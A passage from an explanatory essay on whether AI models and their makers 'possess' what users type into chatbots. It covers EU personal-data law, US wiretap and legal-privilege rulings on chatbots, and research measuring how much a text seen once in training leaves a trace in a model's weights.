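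The judges held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. They also held that pseudonymised data isn't personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the pseudonym may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify them at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters then, so it had to inform them, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in the Global Privacy Law Review, interprets the ruling as explicitly confirming a "relative" approach to personal data.

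The case didn't concern AI, but its reasoning applies to the bakery. Suppose the new model sometimes prints "I'm selling the bakery in March and the staff don't know" and nothing else about the shop. A stranger can't tell whose bakery it is. One of the staff might, after noticing the owner has been meeting an estate agent. The company that runs the chatbot may still have the log with the owner's account details. The same output could then be anonymous for the stranger but personal for the staff member and the company.

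The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July 2026, take up the Court's approach. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation. The EDPB's list of those who might identify someone includes friends, colleagues and neighbours, who often know things that strangers don't. It also includes rogue employees, criminals and intelligence agencies, though not every case requires considering all of them.

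The draft limits how far a company can rely on its own ignorance. If a business partner lacks the skill to identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, that skill counts among the partner's means. A contract clause forbidding identification isn't equivalent to a legal ban. And if a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the person, the EDPB considers the data indirectly personal for the company as well. By that reasoning, a lab that publishes its weights couldn't call them anonymous just because its own engineers don't know whose alarm code they contain.

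The European Commission wanted to write a more permissive version into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have added a paragraph to the definition of personal data. Under the text in the National Law Review, information wouldn't be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

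National governments had removed the paragraph from the draft by 20 February 2026, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents those governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonyms, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a change, the existing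 definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in EDPS v SRB.

### When someone finds a better attack

On the retrieval view, a model might not possess the user's alarm code on Monday but possess it on Tuesday, because a researcher has published a better way to prompt it. This seems wrong, since the model's weights haven't changed. Similarly, clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and Greece lay unread for some three thousand years until Michael Ventris deciphered their script, Linear B, in 1952. They turned out to list sheep, oil and palace workers, and those lists had been in the clay since the tablets were written.

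Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between what is available and what is accessible offers one reply. The information about sheep was available in the tablets all along and became accessible in 1952. Likewise, a new attack on a model reveals a trace that was already there. But anyone who gives this reply has to decide whether "possession" means availability or accessibility. If it means availability, the model possesses whatever the best possible attack would extract, and nobody knows what that attack is. The retrieval view then becomes a version of the containment view whose defenders must also admit that tests can't settle the matter.

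Its defenders can instead accept that what a model possesses may change even if the model doesn't, just as a lock that was secure ten years ago may be insecure today because thieves have learned to open it. European law treats anonymity similarly. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as techniques improve, and once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, data that used to be anonymous is personal again. A company's claim that nobody can get users' words out of its model therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks the company has tried. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted successful tests only as evidence of resistance to the attacks they covered.

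If a model possesses only what known methods can get out, as this second reply holds, a lab could reduce what its model possesses by discouraging research on attacks. The law partly closes this loophole by requiring the company to prove its case and to allow for foreseeable advances in technology. As a view about possession, the reply still needs a similar rule, such as counting the attacks that a competent person could develop with reasonable effort.

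The view also makes possession relative to whoever is asking, so "Does the model have my alarm code?" has no answer until the owner specifies for whom. Elga and Rayo would regard that as normal, since they deny that a bare list of the information someone has explains much, even for people. This relativity also fits the owner's worries, which are about the staff and burglars in particular. The owner can't know who will actually try to get the code, so it makes sense to consider the most capable person who might reasonably try, including anyone that person could hire. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody will try, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. Once the owner has picked such a person, most of the relativity is gone, and the question has a definite answer at any given time.

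Information that affects a model's behaviour but never appears in its words is a harder case for the retrieval view. Suppose a model trained on chats containing an unpublished finding like Mestre's. No prompt gets it to state the finding, but it searches the right part of a DNA database first more often than an otherwise identical model that never trained on those chats. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the finding is available for choosing where to search but not for answering questions. Defenders of the retrieval view can include this case by counting any behaviour as a way of getting something out. They then have to test a model on tasks as well as prompts, and for each task they need a comparison model that differs only in not having trained on those chats.

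## The view that only the company receives what a user says

Defenders of the recipient view start from the act of confiding, whereas the retrieval view treats the owner's alarm code as something stored in a machine, which people may or may not be able to extract. When the bakery owner tells an accountant about the sale, the accountant learns a fact and takes on duties, such as keeping it confidential and using it only for the accounts. If the accountant gossips, the owner has someone to blame and perhaps to sue. A company can take the accountant's place because it can make promises, break them and pay damages, but a set of weights can do none of these things. Defenders conclude that the company receives what the owner typed, and that the weights are just something the company made with it.

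### Being told something

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that acts such as warning someone need "uptake", which means the audience has to understand both the words and what the speaker is doing with them. If you shout "The ice is thin!" at a skater wearing headphones, you have tried to warn the skater and failed. Confiding appears to need uptake too, since a hearer who thinks the news about the bakery is public has no reason to keep it quiet.

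Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) concerns what a hearer gets, beyond evidence, from being told something. A footprint shows that someone walked past, whatever that person intended. A speaker who tells you that someone walked past gives you their word, and you can hold them responsible if it turns out to be false. An eavesdropper may learn as much, but the speaker has given the eavesdropper no assurance. Moran is mainly interested in the responsibility the speaker takes on, but a confidence also puts duties on the hearer, and these too arise between the people in the exchange.

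By these standards, nobody tells a model anything by training it. The software uses the bakery sentence to calculate small adjustments to the model, which takes them much as soft ground takes a footprint. Even someone who believes that chatbots understand their users would have to say that the new model at most overheard the sentence, since the owner was typing to an earlier model.

The company may fail Austin's condition too, which would be a problem for the recipient view. If no employee ever opens the log, nobody there has understood the sentence or realised that it was a secret, and the secret's owner has told no one. Defenders can answer that a company gives uptake in advance, through its arrangements. A bank accepts the cash that a shopkeeper drops into its night safe, although the staff have gone home. Likewise, a company that builds a chatbot, invites the public to bring it their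 problems and publishes terms for what they type has agreed to receive it.

This answer fits how a Canadian tribunal treated what a chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on incorrect information from the airline's chatbot about refunds on bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. So if a chatbot tells the bakery owner, "I'll keep that between us", any promise in those words is probably the company's.

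### Whether anyone is there when software reads

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended the US government's mass collection of communications in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a Washington Post article of December 2005. Computers would first search the data for names and phone numbers of interest. Posner thought this could not invade privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being". In a 2008 essay, *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, he concluded that only a search by a human being should raise legal issues. By this reasoning, training a model on a billion chats would not invade anyone's privacy as long as no person read them.

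That argument is reasonable for a filter that discards nearly everything it scans, but training produces a model that goes on to answer people. Even if the software in between has no experiences, the bakery's staff may still end up learning about the sale.

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson starts from a similar premise in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011) and uses it to argue for protecting people whose data machines process. US courts have long held that when people hand information to someone else, it loses much of its constitutional protection against searches. The Supreme Court applied this rule to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), although only switching equipment had handled them, because the equipment had merely replaced a human operator. Tokson argues that this replacement matters because people don't treat automated equipment as an audience. In his view,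 information that only machines have processed is still private, so the police should need a warrant to get it.

If software can scan a message without intruding on the user because no person is involved, then the user hasn't told anyone anything either. Posner's premise therefore doesn't help a company that wants to process chats freely and then treat its users as having given up their privacy. The premise is also a problem for the recipient view, which requires that a company can receive a confidence no person has read.

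Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy doesn't depend on a conscious reader. In *Privacy in Context* (2010) she describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. An accountant may properly receive the owner's news on the understanding that it goes no further. If the accountant then puts it in a newsletter for clients, the recipient and the terms have changed, and this is unacceptable even if the clients never open the newsletter.

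On this account, the owner can object to training even if no employee looked at the chat. The owner typed the sentence to get help with a business plan, and the company used it to build a product for strangers. Nissenbaum's approach is less clear about what the norms are, since people have used chatbots for only a few years and don't agree on what to expect. It also needs a recipient, and if training on the sentence never changes what any user sees, the company is the only one.

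### Confidences, trade secrets and notices

Courts have had to decide many times what counts as receiving information, and they have given different answers for different purposes.

English judges still decide claims for breach of confidence using the conditions in *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969). Marco Coco had designed a moped engine and discussed it with a manufacturer, which broke off the talks and then built its own moped. The judge, Robert Megarry, required that the information be confidential in nature, that the recipient get it in circumstances creating an obligation of confidence, and that the recipient use it without permission, to the detriment of the person who supplied it, though he left open whether detriment is always necessary. He refused to halt production before the trial, partly because Coco's evidence of what the manufacturer had taken was weak.

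The obligation arises if a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was confidential. A company that invites questions about people's businesses and health could hardly avoid it by arguing that no employee thought about this particular sentence. The user agreement is more likely to be a problem for the owner. Megarry pointed out that no duty arises when someone blurts out a secret in public or shares it in other circumstances that exclude a duty. Terms that allow training may exclude the duty for that purpose. They may also amount to permission, in which case the company has not misused the information, even if its staff later learn it from the new model.

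Suppose the owner has also pasted in the secret recipe for the shop's rye loaf. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats acquiring a trade secret by improper means as a violation in itself, separate from disclosing or using it, but a company that simply accepts what a user types has hardly acquired it improperly. The owner is at more risk than the company, because the Act protects only people who take reasonable measures to keep their secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that someone who discloses a trade secret to others with no obligation to keep it confidential loses their property right in it. If the chatbot's terms impose no such obligation, the recipe may lose its protection as soon as the owner sends it, even if no model is ever trained on it.

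The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also covers "infringing goods", meaning goods whose design, functioning or production significantly benefits from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. If a court were to treat a model as goods, the claimant would have to show how much the model's functioning benefited from the recipe. Evidence about the company's conduct wouldn't be enough, so the parties would have to examine the model.

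In US commercial law, a letter can bind a company before anyone there has opened it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with some variations, a business receives a notice when it comes to the business's attention, or when someone properly delivers it to a place the business has presented as the place for such messages. An organisation's knowledge takes effect in a transaction when it reaches the person handling that transaction, or when it would have reached them if the organisation had reasonable routines for passing on messages.

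By similar reasoning, the owner who reports a leaked alarm code to the alarm company's support chatbot has probably given the company notice, if the company asks customers to report problems there. Telling another company's general-purpose chatbot gives the alarm company no notice. The alarm company also would not meet its obligations by training a model on the report, because the person who resets codes would still not have heard about the leak.

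Patent law is much stricter. An inventor generally can't patent what is already public, and in Europe, disclosing an invention to one person who is free to use it can make it public, even if that person tells no one else. The Court of Appeal in London stated this test in *Humpherson v Syer* (1887), and the European Patent Office likewise requires only one member of the public with no duty of secrecy. But information doesn't become public just by passing through someone's machines. In a 2012 decision, T 2/09, one of the Office's boards of appeal held that an email doesn't become public merely because it travelled over the internet before the inventor applied for the patent.

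Researchers in the Copenhagen team's position, with unpublished results that might lead to a patentable method, would want to know whether a chatbot company is more like an email carrier or a member of the public who is free to use the information. The answer may well depend on how much the terms let the company do with what users type. A company that may process a chat only to answer it resembles the carrier, but the comparison is harder to make if the company may also use the chat to develop its own products, even if it never does so.

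### What a company could do with a call

Californian judges have had to draw the same distinction in cases about customer service software. Section 631 of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits tapping a telephone line. It also prohibits trying "to learn the contents or meaning" of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. Someone who takes part in a conversation isn't eavesdropping on it, so a software vendor's liability depends on whether the vendor counts as a third party.

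In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's to order a pizza and given her address and card number to a voice assistant, without knowing that another company, ConverseNow, was running it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described two tests for whether a vendor is a third party to a call. Under the extension test, a vendor that merely records and stores calls for its client is like the client's tape recorder. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it can use the calls for its own purposes. ConverseNow's website advertised that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations. The judge adopted the capability test and let the case go ahead.

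The judge also cited *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), in which a woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her former husband. California's Supreme Court objected to an unannounced second listener, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". Posner's point about sentience is therefore no defence under this statute.

In an earlier case that the *Taylor* order describes, a customer's first complaint against the software company Salesforce failed because it didn't show that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to its client. The customer then added details alleging that Salesforce used the chats to train AI models and improve its products, and on that basis the same court accepted that Salesforce was a third party.

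In *Ambriz v. Google*, Google's alleged ability to train its models on callers' data was enough for the judge to refuse to dismiss the case in February 2025. The plaintiffs had phoned companies that used Google's software to transcribe calls, answer some of them and make suggestions to human agents. Google compared the software to a tape recorder and argued that its contracts didn't allow it to use the calls for its own purposes without the client's permission. As the National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) explains, Google's terms suggested that it could use the data to improve its models if a client agreed, and a contractual restriction didn't remove that ability. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the judge also rejected Google's argument that it had not trained its model on the data.

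Google also argued that the software had done the listening, and that software isn't a "person" under the statute. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) reports that the judge replied that Google is legally a person and had acted through its technology. The judge's reasoning is very close to the recipient view.

However, being able to use a message isn't the same as reading it. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a woman who had used the chat feature on Converse's website, because her evidence showed at most that Converse's vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). Judge Breyer (2025) had ruled for the defendants on similar grounds that spring in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc*, although his earlier decision in *Javier v. Assurance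 IQ* is the leading authority for the capability test.

These rulings are consistent, because capability determines whether the vendor is an outsider, and the plaintiff still has to prove what the outsider did. The judges in *Ambriz* and *Taylor* ruled before the parties had gathered evidence, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. So neither case established that Google or ConverseNow broke the law.

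In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held, in *Popa v. Microsoft*, that a woman could not sue in federal court over Microsoft software that had recorded her visit to a website, because she had not shown a concrete injury. Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, predicted that the ruling could end claims based on what a company might do with data. It has not done so yet. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, report that another federal court in California adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca* in November 2025. In August 2026 a judge allowed eavesdropping claims against the transcription company Otter.ai to proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

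The outcome can differ under federal law. Farley and Saladrigas describe a January 2026 ruling from Illinois, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which the judge dismissed a claim against the phone company RingCentral. RingCentral sold call transcription and analysis as a service, so it was transcribing and analysing calls in the ordinary course of business, which the federal Wiretap Act permits.

*Ambriz* is still being litigated. Google moved to dismiss a revised complaint in June 2026, arguing that companies such as Home Depot and Verizon had told callers about outside service providers (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)). Google filed its final arguments on that motion in September.

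A newer case concerns people who never chose to use the software. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, describe a suit against Granola, whose notetaking application doesn't appear as a participant in a video meeting. The plaintiff, who had never accepted Granola's terms, says that another participant's copy recorded her. The bakery's staff are in a similar position when the owner types their names and salaries into a chatbot, since the owner can't agree to the terms on their behalf.

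### Chatbots and legal privilege

In 2026 several American judges had to decide whether preparing a legal case with a chatbot counted as telling an outsider about it. Bradley Heppner, a business executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025 he had used Claude to work out possible defences, entering some information from his lawyers, and later shared the results with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. On 10 February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them, and gave his reasons a week later.

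Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claim of privilege over his exchanges with Claude. He held that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim, and that the exchanges weren't confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, as Rakoff read it, the company collects users' inputs and Claude's answers, uses this data to train Claude, and may disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. The training term was one of several that supported his finding on confidentiality, and Heppner would have lost without it.

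Rakoff considered what a user who had accepted the policy could reasonably expect, not whether Anthropic had actually trained a model on Heppner's chats. Anthropic's later statement in the enzyme dispute, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, would therefore have done little to help Heppner, even if his lawyers could have proved it.

The ruling is less clear about who received the information. At one point Rakoff calls Claude itself the third party, and in a footnote he says that Heppner gave up any privilege by sharing information with "Claude and Anthropic". But his reasons for denying confidentiality concern what Anthropic may do with the data, and they would hold even if Claude itself were not a recipient.

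Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and the documents didn't reflect their strategy at the time. He didn't rely on Anthropic's terms to reach this conclusion. He held that the documents had never qualified for the protection, although the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* describes the ruling as a finding of waiver.

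On the day of Rakoff's ruling from the bench, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Detroit, reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself and had used ChatGPT. eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026) quotes Patti as saying that work-product protection is lost only by disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and that chatbots "are tools, not persons". On this reasoning, a provider's right to train on a chat would affect that protection only if it made the chat likely to reach an adversary.

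Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* suggests that such rulings may depend on whether a judge sees a chatbot as a tool or as a third party that can receive disclosures. The difference between attorney-client privilege and work product protection probably explains more. A client can lose the privilege by telling almost any outsider, whereas someone can show work product to a friend and keep the protection. Patti didn't rule on the privilege, but he and Rakoff disagree about whether work product protection covers what people prepare without a lawyer.

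Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, dealt most directly with training. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, wanted to keep his use of AI private. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Braswell (2026) accepted that companies behind widely available chatbots collect user data for training, but held that this does not "automatically waive protections". She noted that Google's computers handle millions of people's email without those people giving up all privacy. The case for privacy may be stronger with chatbots, she added, because companies design them to invite candid disclosure. Morgan kept his work-product protection because an opponent was very unlikely to obtain his chats without a court order, but he had to name the tool he had used.

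Braswell was stricter about the employer's confidential documents. According to Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, neither side could put them into an AI system unless a contract barred the provider from training on them or disclosing them to others, and the provider also had to delete them on request. The training terms hadn't removed the protection for Morgan's own material, but they limited where he could put his former employer's. This is sensible, because Morgan could take a risk with his own notes but had no right to take it for his former employer. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, reports a broader order in another case, which kept all the material the parties had exchanged out of open-loop AI tools and required closed systems instead.

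Two state courts sided with *Warner* and *Morgan* in June. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas business court judge privately reviewed the disputed ChatGPT conversations and held that a non-lawyer had not lost work-product protection by using ChatGPT (Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026)). The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York judge blocked a demand for a person's whole ChatGPT account. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge held that using an AI tool does not surrender confidentiality. That holding goes further than *Warner* and is hard to reconcile with what Rakoff said about Claude's users, although neither judge's ruling binds the other.

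These judges considered who the user had dealt with, what the provider was allowed to do and who was likely to see the result. None of them examined a model's weights, so a provider that deleted every chat without training on it could have got the same ruling as one that trained on all of them, if their terms were the same.

### When the weights leave the company

The recipient view explains duties better than the other three because the owner can hold a company, but not a matrix of numbers, to terms. Mestre likewise addressed his complaint to Anthropic, not Claude. The view also draws attention to the company's logs, which may contain a readable copy of the alarm code regardless of what training does.

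But the company can pass on the weights without passing on its duties. It can license them to another firm, sell them in a bankruptcy or publish them, and a thief can copy them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers under a licence. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had trained LLaMA on publicly available text, so no user's secrets were at stake. If a model trained on private chats leaked in the same way, the people who downloaded it would also receive any trace of the owner's alarm code, though they had promised the owner nothing.

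English law can extend a duty of confidence to some of these people. In the 1988 *Spycatcher* case over a former intelligence officer's memoirs, the House of Lords judge Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up must respect the confidence without having agreed to anything. But the passer-by can see that the document is confidential, while a stranger who asks a downloaded model about bakeries and gets an answer mentioning a sale in March has no reason to think that it came from someone's private chat.

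*Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013) shows how much this knowledge matters. A consultant had used a company's trade secrets to develop a mosquito net for a new business. The UK Supreme Court held that one of the founders of that business was not liable for breach of confidence, because she had never had the secrets and didn't know that anyone had used them to make the net. Someone who builds a product on downloaded weights could be in the same position. The secret's owner could then sue only the original company, and only if that company still exists and its terms didn't permit what it did.

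Defenders of the recipient view can reply that this rightly blames the company, which took on a duty of confidence and broke it by releasing the weights, just as an accountant would by leaving a client's file on a train. But publishing the model discloses the alarm code if the model prints it on request, and not if the model is no more likely to print it than one that never trained on the chat. We can't say whether the company kept the owner's confidence without knowing which of these models it released.

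Even if only companies can receive a confidence, a model's weights could still contain one. A library can possess a diary although nobody has ever told the library anything, and a burglar who finds an alarm code in the diary can use it whether or not the diary's author was addressing anyone.

No experiment will settle what "possess" means, but the four views also depend on facts, such as whether training on a text once leaves a trace in the finished model. If it leaves none, the containment, retrieval and patterns views all imply the same answer for the bakery owner, who then only has to worry about the company's own copies.

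If the model retains a trace of what a user said, it matters whether anyone can extract the text and how much effort that takes. On the containment and retrieval views, possession depends directly on this. On the recipient view, it determines whether a company that shares the model's weights has also shared its users' secrets.

The remaining question is whether a company can limit the trace a user's sentence leaves in the model before it knows which sentences will matter or what attacks people will invent. Such a limit would still hold if people who aren't bound by the company's promises obtained the weights.

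## Whether a text seen once leaves a trace

Almost every text in a batch changes the weights at least a little. Researchers have measured how large the change is and how much of it remains at the end of training.

### What one training step does

A text's gradient, g, is a list of how steeply its loss changes with each weight. In the simplest kind of training, each step takes the average gradient of the B texts in the batch, multiplies it by a small number η (the learning rate) and subtracts the result from the weights. If the step is small, the loss on the bakery sentence changes by about

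−(η/B) × [g(bakery) · g(bakery) + sum of g(bakery) · g(other) over the other texts].

The dot means multiplying two lists weight by weight and adding up the products. Multiplying a list by itself this way gives a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so the sentence's own contribution lowers its loss and makes the sentence more probable. The other texts may strengthen or weaken this effect. For example, a chat in which "I'm selling the bakery in" continues with "April" weakens it.

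Labs generally use a more elaborate rule that also carries part of each update into the following steps. This carry-over, called momentum, can keep increasing a text's effect for a while after the step that trained on it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, put new texts into a single batch while training models from Pythia, an open research family. The length of the longest passage the models could reproduce peaked 25 to 100 steps later.

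After that, other texts keep changing the same weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the direction of an update matches the direction that would improve the model on a particular text. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means the update makes no difference on that text, and a negative score means it makes the model worse on it. A text's own update scored about 0.18 for ordinary texts, about 0.25 for rare texts that the finished model could recite, and 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts with more than five copies.

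The rest of the training data tended to damage the model's memory of heavily copied texts, so it needed the repeated copies to retain them. On average, the other data did not damage its memory of rare texts. This is possible because a model with a billion weights can change in a great many ways without affecting its memory of one particular sentence. These results don't show that the model would retain the bakery sentence, however. The researchers picked rare texts that the finished model could still recite, so they were bound to find mostly texts that had survived training. They also counted texts with up to five copies as rare.

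### Why text teaches more than a rating

All this applies when a company trains a model to predict the conversation itself. Much less information can reach the model if the company uses only the owner's thumbs-up. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) roughly estimated the difference. When a model trains on text, every token supplies some information. When it trains on rewards, it writes a whole answer, often thousands of tokens long, and gets one score. A score that only distinguishes right from wrong carries about one bit. In one of the paper's experiments, with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each, the rewards carried about 320,000 bits in total.

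If the argument is right, a model should need very little capacity to store what it learns from rewards. Researchers can test this with LoRA, the method in the title, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Thinking Machines found that an 8-billion-weight model learned from rewards as well with about 3 million added weights as it did when all its weights could change. When the company trained on large collections of text instead, small sets of added weights ran out of capacity and learning slowed.

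A training text that includes the alarm code "704918" supplies all 20 bits of the code at once. If a model instead had to guess the code and have each guess rated right or wrong, each rating would supply only about 0.00002 bits on average, because nearly all of them would be "wrong". The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs on a similar task, memorizing a random number, and reports that the theory held. One example is enough if it contains the number, whereas more right-or-wrong rewards are needed as the range of possible numbers grows.

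Feedback can carry more than one bit per answer. *sft v rl* (2025), a round-up of the debate, includes the objection that a company can supply far more information by rewarding single tokens instead of whole answers. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* goes further by having evaluators write down their reasons. If the owner's written complaint about a reply became training material, the model would again be learning from the owner's text.

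A few bits can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the arithmetic but notes that rewards can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. Its explanation, which it calls speculative, is that every bit of reward concerns the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text doesn't. Rewards could therefore pass on a finding like Mestre's more easily than an alarm code. Singling out one of a thousand regions in a DNA database takes only about 10 bits, and if a model already searches the right region occasionally, rewards need only make it do so more often. The model would almost never print the alarm code 704918, so there would be nothing to reward.

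### Planting secrets

Real secrets make poor test material, because a model may guess them or may have trained on them elsewhere. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues instead planted canaries, which are made-up secrets such as "the random number is" followed by random digits. After training, they ranked all the numbers that could have filled the gap by the probability the model gave them. The canary's exposure is

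exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(canary's rank).

If 704918 were a canary among the million six-digit codes, rank 1 would give an exposure of 19.9 bits and rank 500,000 would give 1 bit. A code that was never in the training data is equally likely to have any rank from one to a million, so its exposure averages about 1.4 bits. Half of such codes reach 1 bit by chance, and about one in a thousand reaches 10. An exposure of 10 bits is therefore good evidence of a trace if a researcher planted a single canary, but among a thousand canaries, about one would be expected to reach 10 bits by chance.

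Exposure depends only on how a code ranks against the other possible codes, so a code can score the full 19.9 bits even if the model would almost never print it. Exposure is therefore a sensitive test for a trace, but it is a poor measure of how likely someone is to get the code from the model.

Carlini's team also tested Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times into its huge training set reached an exposure of only about 10. But models in 2018 were far smaller than today's and worked differently, so that result can't show whether a text seen once leaves a trace in a chatbot.

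### The same model with and without the text

For ordinary writing, the best comparison is with the model that would have existed without the text. In 2021 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the name counterfactual memorization to the difference

(average score on the text of models trained with it) − (average score on the text of models trained without it),

where the score can be the text's log-probability per token.

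In 2026 a team in Stockholm avoided the expense of training two large models for a comparison by using a published model as one of them. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, along with its training data and the order in which the software processed them. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of that training, which covers 50 billion tokens, with some of the data replaced. They sorted scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which text of each pair went into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had trained on neither text.

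The study's main result covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted text was new to the model and was inserted once. On average, that single exposure left a trace, raising the log-probability by 0.0221 per token, which made a typical token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted text gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

If the bakery sentence gained at the same rate, its 14 tokens would become about 36% more probable as a whole. That is a gain of less than half a bit, and specifying the sentence might take about 60 bits. A burglar whose chance of guessing the alarm code improved by 36% would still need more than 700,000 attempts on average. Surprising text may gain more. Banaei and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.0564 per token for a group of artificial texts that included random tokens, though scores for such texts varied greatly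 between training runs.

Another measurement in this experiment gives some support to the patterns view. Papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable, because one model had trained on so many other papers of the same sort. They gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. A model could get better at predicting the owner's chat mainly by training on other people's chats about small businesses. Anyone who compared the two models on that chat alone would mistake this general improvement for a trace of the owner's words, which is why the researchers subtracted the gain of each text's partner.

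The trace doesn't depend entirely on exact wording either. In a side experiment, the team inserted the source code of scientific papers and then tested the models on text taken from the finished PDFs. About a third of the effect carried over, though the estimate is rough.

### How much of the trace survives

Banaei and colleagues also tested copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps. The gain from a text jumped when the model trained on it and then faded. After 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 68% of the peak remained, and after 12,000 to 16,000 steps, 19% did. The true decline is probably larger, because the first measurement came on average about 500 steps after the model trained on the text.

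In the finished model, texts from early in the stage had left about as strong a trace as texts from near the end. Because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during the stage, early texts changed the weights much more than late ones did, but most of that early effect had faded by the end, while most of the late effect remained. Testing only the finished model would have missed this difference. If the learning rate had fallen in some other way, one group might have left a much stronger trace than the other.

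Before releasing a chatbot, a company normally trains the model further on example answers, preferences and rewards. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official version of this training, and 89% of the average effect survived. But a particular text's gain before this training only weakly predicted its gain afterwards.

### Copies, timing and size

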